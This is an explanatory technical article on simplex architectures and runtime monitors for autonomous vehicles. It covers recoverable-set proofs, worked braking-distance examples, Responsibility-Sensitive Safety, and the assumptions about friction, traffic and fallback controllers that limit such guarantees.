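# Verifying runtime monitors and simplex architectures for autonomous vehicles when tests do not fully cover the learned components

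## What are simplex architectures and runtime monitors?

A simplex architecture is a design for a control system that includes a component nobody has managed to verify. A complex, capable controller runs the machine most of the time, while a much simpler controller stands by. Software called a runtime monitor selects which of the two controls the machine, many times a second. The design comes from industrial control in the 1990s. Researchers now apply it to autonomous vehicles, where the complex controller consists largely of neural networks. They hope engineers will need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.

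For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight, dry road, with another car stopped in its lane. The neural network that interprets camera images misses the stopped car, perhaps because it stands at an odd angle, so the driving software keeps commanding a steady speed. The monitor gets the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner (a lidar), independently of that network. Ten times a second, it computes whether the car could still stop in time after following the current command for one more cycle.

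A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. When the gap is 43 metres, one more cycle will reduce it to 41, which is still enough, so the monitor does nothing. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 41 metres and one more cycle would leave only 39, so the monitor switches control from the driving software to the simple controller. The simple controller brakes at full force, and the car stops about a metre short. A real design would add a margin for slow brakes and noisy sensors.

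### The parts and the control cycle

A learned component is any part of the driving software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The learned controller is the learned component, or chain of them, that normally controls steering, braking and acceleration. While the vehicle drives, the runtime monitor checks whether the learned controller may keep control. If not, a simple fallback controller takes over. Many papers call the fallback controller the baseline, backup or safety controller.

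A monitor has to keep the vehicle in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time, so a monitor that waited for the first sign of contact would intervene too late.

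Each control cycle then runs as follows. The sensors supply an estimate of the vehicle's state. The learned controller computes the command it would like to send, u_des, and the fallback controller computes its own command, u_b. The monitor evaluates a switching condition, and the command that reaches the brakes and steering is

u_act = u_b if the switching condition holds, and u_des otherwise.

The designer also has to decide when the learned controller gets control back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the switching condition clears, which can cause jerky switching between the two controllers. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a human operator's approval. Hobbs and colleagues treat simplex as one type of runtime assurance, which covers any design that keeps a system safe by checking and overriding it in operation.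 Other types adjust the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, whereas simplex replaces it.

The parts also need protection from one another. For *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small rover with a camera and a lidar, and ran both controllers on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, splits the chip into two isolated domains. One runs the neural networks under a general-purpose system such as Linux. The other runs the monitor, the fallback controller, and the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors. Isolation guards against hacking and crashes. The switch to the fallback also handles late outputs, which matter because a correct braking command that arrives late may be no better than a wrong one. Graphics processors deliver a network's output quickly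 on average, but the delay varies widely.

### Where the design came from

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed simplex because factories and defence systems were running outdated software that an upgrade might bring down. The problem did not involve machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose line manager refused a process improvement that had already worked on a pilot line. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars.

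The standard protection at the time was to run the software on several computers and let them vote on each output. Voting works well when a computer breaks, but badly when engineers upgrade the software. If they upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed judging new software by its effect on the plant instead of by whether its outputs matched the old ones. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those that involve damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. If the plant could not fail safely by itself, a trusted "safety unit" contained a controller that could keep it in a safe operational state. They demonstrated the idea with a computer-controlled inverted pendulum, inviting the audience to insert bugs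 into the control software while it ran.

The best-known form of the principle comes from Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which divides a control system into a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes the principle more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

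Sorting a list is the simplest case. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, supposes that engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter how faulty the fast program is.

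Driving lacks that final check, since no quick test can establish that a steering command is the right one. Sha argues that the monitor only has to determine whether the simple controller could still handle the state after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to a state outside that range and accepts the rest. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under normal control, the aircraft was supposed to stay within the envelope that the secondary controller could stabilise.

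### Why the idea suits neural networks

Ordinary verification compares a program with a specification. For a conventional braking routine, an engineer can write down the rule, trace it through the code, and look for inputs that break it. An engineer can't trace a rule this way through a neural network that finds cars in images, because the network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set during training, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

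Camera and lidar inputs make formal verification harder. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects, distances and movement over time, while perception networks work on pixels and internal features. To express "Do not hit a stopped car" as a condition on camera images, researchers would have to define which arrays of pixels contain a stopped car, and a precise definition would largely remove the need for the network. The same problem arises with point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that a lidar returns. Even where researchers can write a usable specification, Zheng and colleagues note, formal verification scales badly to large models.

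Retraining the network with new data, such as another month of driving, changes weights throughout it, so a proof or test result for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

Simplex appears to sidestep all of this, because the monitor does not depend on how the learned controller works inside. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying the safety mechanism becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the main controller changes. The unverified controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Nobody had to verify the pilot. (The ground,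 unlike traffic, also stayed where the map put it.)

Nesti and colleagues treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and put all safety-critical functions elsewhere. Other groups have adapted the parts of the simplex architecture. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes in a survey, pairs a neural-network controller with a verified baseline. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that applies the simplex idea to perception instead of control. Zheng and colleagues (October 2026) still use a simplex arrangement as the runtime layer of their proposed assurance scheme.

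Designers still need to know something about the learned controller, though. According to a slide summary of Sha's 2001 article, the high-performance subsystem is held to the same rigorous development standard as the high-assurance one. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that runtime assurance should supplement some level of confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### Three meanings of "verified"

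When someone describes a simplex vehicle as verified, the word can carry any of three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

*The switching software is correct.* In the opening example, this claim about the code means that the monitor switches on time whenever the computed stopping distance exceeds the gap that would remain. Sha lists three requirements for such a claim: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts, the simple parts always run within their deadlines, and they still function under every fault that the designers have assumed. Proving the claim does not establish that 40 metres was the right number.

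*The monitor and fallback keep a modelled vehicle safe.* This claim is about equations of motion and assumptions about brakes, sensors and surroundings. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues compute the set of states from which a fallback controller provably meets its specification. They argue that many simplex papers lose the guarantee the architecture was supposed to provide because they assume this step has already been done. But even a complete proof covers only the model. If the road is wet and the real car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop, and a monitor that switches at 41 metres will let it crash even if all the code works as designed.

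Passengers and regulators care about whether the real vehicle meets a risk target on real roads, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. That depends on data about how often roads are wet, how often cars stop in live lanes, and how often the learned controller and the monitor's sensors fail together.

Mathematical proof can settle the claims about the code and about the modelled vehicle, but the claim about real roads is always an uncertain estimate. The question is how much of that estimate the two proofs can support, and how much must still come from testing the learned controller. Those tests run mostly in simulation and do not cover everything the vehicle may meet.

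### The vocabulary of testing and risk

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. A developer might limit it to divided highways in daylight, below 120 km/h. Testers describe traffic situations within the ODD at several levels of detail, including logical and concrete scenarios. A logical scenario is a situation with parameter ranges. For example, the vehicle approaches a stopped car at 10 to 30 m/s, and the stopped car comes into view 20 to 120 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, say at 20 m/s and 90 metres, so that a simulator or a test track can run it.

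A coverage metric measures how much of a defined set of situations, parameters or software elements the tests have exercised. For example, a tester could divide the speed range above into four bands and the distance range into five, which makes 20 boxes, and run one concrete scenario in each. Coverage of those boxes would then be 100 per cent. This figure depends heavily on where the tester drew the lines, and it does not reflect how often each box occurs in traffic.

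That missing information is the operational profile, the probability with which each scenario occurs in real driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use it to define the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs, as the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile:

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

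Here x ranges over all the concrete scenarios in the ODD, I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses. If approaches to a stopped car make up one scenario in a thousand, and the vehicle fails in one in ten thousand of them, they add one in ten million to the pfs.

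Residual risk is the chance of harm per scenario, mile or hour that remains after all testing and protection. Zhao and colleagues argue that it stays unknown even at full coverage, because coverage counts the parts of the input space that have been tested and does not translate directly into a probability of failure. When tests run in a simulator, any estimate of residual risk also depends on simulation fidelity, which is how closely simulated results match those on the road for the intended purpose.

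A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses a safety case instead of a single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A simplex diagram is not enough to make this argument. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a controller and fallback drawn as separate boxes may still share sensors, power, processors and memory. According to the paper, the safety case must examine each of these, and show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe once it has control.

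## What can be proved without testing the learned controller?

A simplex proof can show that a modelled vehicle never enters an unsafe state, whatever commands the learned controller sends. The proof uses no test data about the learned controller because the result does not depend on how that controller picks its commands. It relies on assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors, its timing and its fallback controller, and any of these assumptions can be false on a real road.

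### The argument, step by step

The designer starts by defining a set U of unsafe states. For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, U contains every state in which the gap has shrunk to zero. The designer then looks for a set R of recoverable states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- Once the fallback controller takes over in R, the car stays in R for good.

The second property excludes states that are not yet unsafe but can no longer be kept from becoming so, like that of the car two feet from the wall. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) take R to be the largest set with both properties. A smaller set also works, but it leads to earlier interventions.

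At each check, the monitor receives the learned controller's proposed command. It computes every state the car could reach under that command before the next check, allowing for disturbances such as wind up to an assumed limit. If all of those states lie in R, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

The proof is by induction. The designer shows that the car starts in R and that, if it is in R at one check, it will still be in R at the next.

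1. The car starts in R. This is the *start premise*, and somebody has to make sure of it before switching the learned controller on.
2. Suppose the car is in R at some check and the monitor accepts the command. The car then stays in R until the next check, because the monitor has just computed that it will. This step uses the *state premise* (the sensors report the car's true situation), the *model premise* (the equations cover everything the real car might do) and the *timing premise* (the check finishes on time, and the actuators carry out the command that the monitor checked).
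3. Suppose instead that the monitor rejects the command. The fallback controller takes over from a state in R, so the car stays in R. This step uses the *fallback premise*, that the fallback controller really does keep the car in R. It also relies on the state, model and timing premises.
4. Either way, the car is in R at the next check, and the same reasoning applies there and at every later check. R contains no unsafe state, so the car never reaches one. This last step is only as good as the definition of U, which has to include everything that counts as harm.

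The proof holds whether the controller is a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random-number generator. It does not show that the car will make any progress, because it also holds for a monitor that rejects every command and so keeps the car parked.

### A stopped car, with numbers

The opening example left no time for the brakes to respond. Suppose the car again approaches a fixed obstacle at 20 m/s, and its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay. Half a second passes between the last accepted command and the start of braking: 0.1 s until the next check, and 0.4 s for the brakes to respond. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the distance needed is

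d = vt + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres.

At a gap of 45 metres, the monitor accepts a command to hold the speed. One cycle later the gap is 43 metres, slightly too little for another cycle, so the monitor rejects the same command. The car rolls another 8 metres before the brakes respond, then stops with less than 2 metres to spare. If the learned controller had commanded a higher speed, the monitor would have had to use that speed in the formula and would have intervened earlier.

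On a slippery road the car might brake at only 3 m/s². It then needs 10 + 66.7 metres to stop, or about 77. A monitor programmed with 6 m/s² still does not intervene until the gap is 43 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 50 km/h. The proof is still correct, but its model premise is false because the designer put states into R that are not recoverable on this road, so step 3 fails.

The designer could assume a deceleration of 3 m/s² everywhere, but the monitor would then brake some 33 metres too early on dry roads. Another option is to check the model while driving. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes ModelPlex, which generates two monitors from a proof. A controller monitor checks each command against the proved model, and a model monitor checks whether the car's observed motion fits that model.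 The model monitor would probably detect low friction too late, because a car cruising at a steady speed uses little of the available grip and so moves in much the same way on dry and icy asphalt. The difference appears when the car brakes, and by then it should have started braking 33 metres earlier. The paper's experiments used only the controller monitor and assumed that the model was nearly accurate.

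### NASA's machine-checked proof

An informal proof by induction can hide gaps, particularly about what happens between checks. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, closed these gaps for small unmanned aircraft at NASA's Langley Research Center. It used Plaidypvs, a tool for reasoning about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Plaidypvs runs inside the theorem prover PVS, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules.

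They proved a general rule for simplex switching. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which the learned controller may keep control, and G a condition, chosen by the designer, from which the fallback can take over. S then holds forever if the designer can prove three things about a particular aircraft:

- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- From any safe state, the learned controller can run until the next check without violating S, and M or G holds afterwards.
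- From any state where G holds, the fallback controller preserves S however long it runs.

The rule treats the learned controller as a black box and assumes that at most time τ passes between checks. Each worked example also constrains the black box a little by assuming limits on speed. Without a speed limit, an aircraft could travel any distance between two checks.

In one example, one drone follows another along a line. Both fly at speeds between V_min and V_max, and the fallback slows the follower with deceleration A. Working through the formal proof revealed that the sampling interval τ must be at most (V_max − V_min)/A. In a second example, a fixed-wing aircraft has to stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller may fly the aircraft within an inner circle, and outside it the fallback turns the aircraft back towards the centre. The ring between the two circles has to be as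 wide as the distance the aircraft can cover in τ plus twice its largest turning radius. Another version of the rule covers handing control back to the learned controller.

The switching distance printed for the drone example cannot be right. It simplifies to D + (V_max − V_min)²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, where D is the required separation. That is less than the follower needs even if it brakes immediately, and it shrinks as checks become less frequent. This is presumably a misprint, but an engineer who copied it into a monitor would introduce a bug, since no theorem prover has verified the printed formula. The formal version is in NASA's public proof library. Slagel and colleagues also do not address the difficulties of deploying such a monitor in an industrial system.

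### Computing the recoverable set in advance

For straight-line braking, R comes from a single formula. For a car that steers around a track, engineers usually need reachability analysis, which calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. The exact set of reachable states generally cannot be calculated, so the tools build a somewhat larger set from simple shapes such as boxes. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact one. When a new round of calculation adds no new states, the tool has reached a fixpoint, and the result holds for unlimited time.

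The overestimate keeps the proof sound, but it also leaves many states that the fallback could handle outside the proven R, so the monitor intervenes when it need not. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) address this in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* by enlarging R as the vehicle runs. When a command would take the vehicle outside R, their tool first tries to prove that the fallback could handle the new states too. If that fails, the tool tries to repair the fallback by searching for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into R, and adds the patch only after verifying it. They proved that both operations preserve the two properties of R.

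In one example, a number x must stay between −3 and 8, while the advanced controller pushes it as high as it can. The initial analysis proves recoverability only for the range from −1 to 2. An extra proof raises the upper end to 4. At 6, the original fallback would let x keep rising past the limit, so the tool adds a patch of two "down" commands. Another repair extends the recoverable range, R, to 8.

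They also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. Computing the initial R took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each extension took less than a second, and an ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap required many extensions and later laps about 40 each. Repair was much slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the fallback in a simulator before the vehicle goes into service.

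The car in this model can change speed instantaneously, so it stops immediately when the fallback commands it to. This removes braking distance, which was the whole difficulty in the example of the stopped car. The method does not depend on this simplification, but the timings might, because a model with acceleration would be harder to analyse.

### Computing reachable states while the car drives

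A monitor can also skip the advance calculation and compute, in each cycle, only what could happen from the current state. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tried this in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a lidar, a stereo camera and a small Nvidia computer. Twenty times a second, the monitor takes the proposed steering command, assumes the car will hold it for one second, and computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach. If a box touches a wall or a traffic cone, the fallback takes over. The monitor has 25 milliseconds for this. It computes a coarse answer first, then uses any remaining time to repeat the calculation, halving the time step each time, which removes some false alarms.

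The researchers tested four learned controllers. One steered from camera images using a network with about 1.6 million parameters, and the others used lidar distances. None had been trained with obstacles. In 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute each, the car crashed 93 times. The physical car never crashed in 80 runs, but its track had no obstacles other than the walls. The track was also less than a metre wide for most of its length, so the monitor intervened so often that the learned controllers drove for only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings.

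The one-tenth-scale car crashed 93 times even though its monitor's calculation was provably sound. The calculation shows that the car will hit nothing *if it holds its command for one second*. The induction requires that the fallback can still save the car after the next cycle, which the one-second horizon only approximates. Musau and colleagues chose that horizon after measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. Their fallback, an algorithm that steers towards the widest gap, had no proof either, and they say that the architecture as a whole offers no guarantee. The simulator also used a different friction model from the physical car and, as in the slippery-road problem, needed a longer horizon. The crashes stopped once they lengthened it.

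In a longer study, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added moving opponents, which they assumed would hold their speed and direction over the horizon. They ran each simulated setting five times without the simplex architecture and five times with it. These four settings, all with static obstacles on the track, show how much the results varied:

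| Main controller | Speed | Opponents | Crashes without simplex | Crashes with simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 0.5 m/s | 2 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | 1.5 m/s | 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | 1.5 m/s | 2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gap follower | 0.5 m/s | 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Simplex eliminated crashes in most settings, including every one with the path follower. In the last row, however, the car crashed in every run with Simplex and in none without it. Five runs are few, but a complete reversal is unlikely to be chance. The fallback premise matters because an intervention is only as safe as the controller that takes over.

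The same study found that making the model premise easier to satisfy reduced how often the camera network drove. The network drove for 80 per cent of the time when the monitor treated the car's motor and acceleration parameters as exact, and for 45 per cent when it allowed for errors of up to 30 per cent. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, an allowance of 45 per cent left the network in control for less than 2 per cent of the time. A monitor designed to allow for any road surface may therefore rarely let the learned controller drive.

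Lin and colleagues compare theorem proving with online reachability analysis. Theorem proving covers unlimited time and leaves the car only quick arithmetic, but it takes human effort and suits simple vehicle models. Reachability analysis can handle more detailed models, including tyre forces, but only covers a limited time horizon. Lin and colleagues combine the two by letting their racing car leave the set of states with the long-term guarantee as long as reachability analysis shows no imminent collision. If a collision is imminent, the fallback steers the car back towards a stored safe state.

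### Checking a plan instead of a fallback controller

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback controller beforehand. Their monitor always keeps a complete escape plan in memory, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. In each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
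2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The monitor simulates the plan, or uses reachability analysis if disturbances matter, and asks whether the vehicle would stay safe throughout it and forever afterwards.
4. If so, the monitor stores the new plan in place of the old one. If not, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
5. The vehicle carries out the next command of whichever plan is in memory.

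In the stopped-car example, a plan might be "hold 20 m/s for one more cycle, then brake fully until stationary". At 45 metres this plan passes the check, and the car carries out the first command, holding 20 m/s. At 43 metres a new plan of the same kind fails the check, so the car continues with the old plan, whose next command is to brake.

The induction now runs over plans instead of states. The vehicle starts with a safe plan in memory, and the monitor only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle therefore stays safe no matter what either controller outputs. The monitor rejects any unsafe plan from the fallback controller, so they can use a neural network as the fallback. In simulations with 15 F-16s crossing a circle, the neural networks caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly, but with the monitor the aircraft stayed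 at least 1,500 feet apart.

The fallback premise has moved into the monitor, which now has to do much more work in every cycle. The model premise remains in full. If the monitor checks a braking plan with the wrong friction value, the plan is as dangerous as a braking controller verified with that value. The plan must also end in a state that is safe indefinitely. For a car this usually means standing still, which is not always safe in a live lane.

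A monitor that rejects everything also satisfies the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem about interference. Under this theorem, the learned controller keeps control throughout if a safe plan always exists after its commands, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners and reachability tools do not fully meet these conditions, so unnecessary interventions remain.

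### Handing control back

In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback keeps control permanently after taking over, so a car that brakes for an obstacle would never resume its journey. Their Neural Simplex Architecture returns control to the learned controller once the vehicle is well inside R, or once a simulation of the next several steps predicts no new intervention. A poorly chosen return condition causes jerky switching but no danger, because the monitor still checks every command.

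Neural Simplex also uses the interruption to retrain the network. While the fallback drives, the network runs in "shadow mode", where it keeps outputting commands but the vehicle does not execute them. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the vehicle out of R.

Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, using two standard algorithms and a million time steps. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained on the replacement. The resulting controllers still produced an unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs. When the researchers penalised unrecoverable commands instead, the controllers produced none. A network may keep producing such commands if its training never includes their consequences.

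Retraining in the field undermines earlier test evidence, but the induction survives, since it never mentioned the network.

### What two working machines left out

Nesti and colleagues built two physical systems, and both departed from the full argument. The first balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. They calculated R as an ellipsoid around the upright position, and every 2 milliseconds the monitor checks whether the pendulum is still inside it. Step 2 of the induction requires the monitor to check the *predicted* state instead, because one bad command could carry the pendulum from inside R to a state from which it cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they omitted the prediction because computing time was limited and their R was a cautious underestimate. In place of a proof for this step, they report that the problem never arose in extensive experiments.

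The researchers did not calculate a recoverable set for their rover. Its monitor divides the space around the rover into three zones, limiting speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost and 1 m/s in the next, and ordering a stop in the innermost. The wheels slipped so much on the corridor floor that the researchers set these limits by trial. The rover stopped short of a wall from its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second.

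They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. They considered this safe because the neural network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. That is an assumption about the learned controller, the one component the argument was supposed to leave out. In a later test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's output. The rover swerved close enough to the walls to trigger the speed limits but still reached the end of the corridor.

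## What must the proof assume about traffic and safe stopping?

A stopped car is an easy obstacle because the designer knows where it will be in two seconds, but a moving car may brake, swerve or reverse. The set R of recoverable states depends on which of these actions the designer assumes are possible. If other road users may do anything, almost no state is recoverable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in the middle lane of a highway, surrounded by other cars. It can do nothing to stop them from driving into it. They write that a car forbidden from entering such positions would have to stay in the parking lot.

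The induction proof therefore also needs a *traffic premise*, which states that other road users keep within stated limits. If the designer assumes narrow limits, the car can drive normally, but real drivers will sometimes exceed them. Drivers exceed wider limits less often, but the car must then drive more cautiously.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, set out to prove that a car will never cause a crash, having given up on proving that it will never be in one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It covers rear-end collisions, reckless cutting-in, right of way and places with limited visibility. It also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

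The rule for following distance shows how this works. Suppose the car ahead, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at up to b_front. The car behind, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a. It then brakes at no less than b_own until it stops. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v_f²/(2b_front),

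or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking ahead of 8 m/s². The rear car reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, so

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

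That is about two seconds of travel, close to the gap that learner drivers are commonly taught to leave.

When the gap falls below d, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_own or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. They prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_front.

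*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) maps these rules onto the simplex architecture. The distance condition becomes the monitor's switching condition, the proper response becomes the fallback controller, and the learned controller regains control once the gap is comfortably large. The response time must then cover both the monitor's cycle and the braking delay. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

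Under RSS, a car in heavy traffic works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This only works because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking car would have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS makes the rear car responsible for its own gap, so the proof does not rule out being hit by a driver who fails to keep one.

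The value of b_front is an assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. The safest choice would be to assume that it can stop instantly, but the gap in the example would then grow to 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver may expect of the others.

### Checking against every lawful movement

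Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, let the car calculate what the surrounding traffic could do. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a cycle that works with any planner, learned or not:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory, usually one that suits the most likely behaviour of the other traffic.
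2. Prediction software computes every place that each other road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
3. The monitor finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which it knows that an escape still exists.
4. From that point, it plans an escape that avoids all those places and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
5. If this succeeds, the car may start on the new trajectory. Otherwise it continues with the last one that passed, including its escape.

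This approach is similar to the stored escape plans of Mehmood and colleagues, but adds a model of lawful traffic. The car can also escape by swerving, which it can start later than braking, but only if the neighbouring lane or shoulder is free. With the braking, steering and reaction limits that Pek and Althoff used, a car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) needs about 28 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle but only about 17 metres to move over by one lane.

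They carried out 127 driving experiments in a BMW 7 Series. In one series, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy vehicle. In other tests, it swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and around a foam pedestrian with simulated movements. The car stayed safe in every experiment, but none of them put the method in control among several real road users.

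For more complicated traffic, the researchers recorded scenes around Munich and ran the method on them in simulation. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The software looks three to six seconds ahead, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020).

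Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, tested three planners on two of the scenes. One of the planners ignored all other traffic. When that planner was used for a left turn across a cycle lane, the safety layer stopped the car before it entered the intersection, braking at up to 6 m/s², and the car then completed the turn safely.

The other scene shows a limit of the guarantee. A pedestrian walks along the pavement looking at a phone, then steps into the road. The model's rules forbid pedestrians from crossing in front of passing vehicles, so the prediction would normally have excluded this movement. Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian in advance, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate predictive module could decide when to drop such a rule. That module would have to predict who is about to break the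 law, and the proof does not cover its errors.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, because some may not. Their own assumption of lawful driving has the same weakness, as in the case of the jaywalker. They add that if a collision does happen, they can prove that somebody else broke the rules. That proof may settle who is liable, but a safety case must also count the people hurt in crashes the car did not cause.

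### When friction and braking are uncertain

Even if everyone drives lawfully, the car still needs information about how hard it and the other vehicles can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to keep Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) safe without making it too restrictive. Driving conditions vary so widely that a car that always allows for the worst of them will often be unable to drive normally.

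The 40-metre example shows how much the numbers matter. Both cars travel at 20 m/s throughout, with the same response time and acceleration as before:

| Situation | Own braking (m/s²) | Braking ahead (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| Car ahead has better brakes | 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| Own car brakes less well | 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| Both cars brake half as hard | 2 | 4 | 70.5 |

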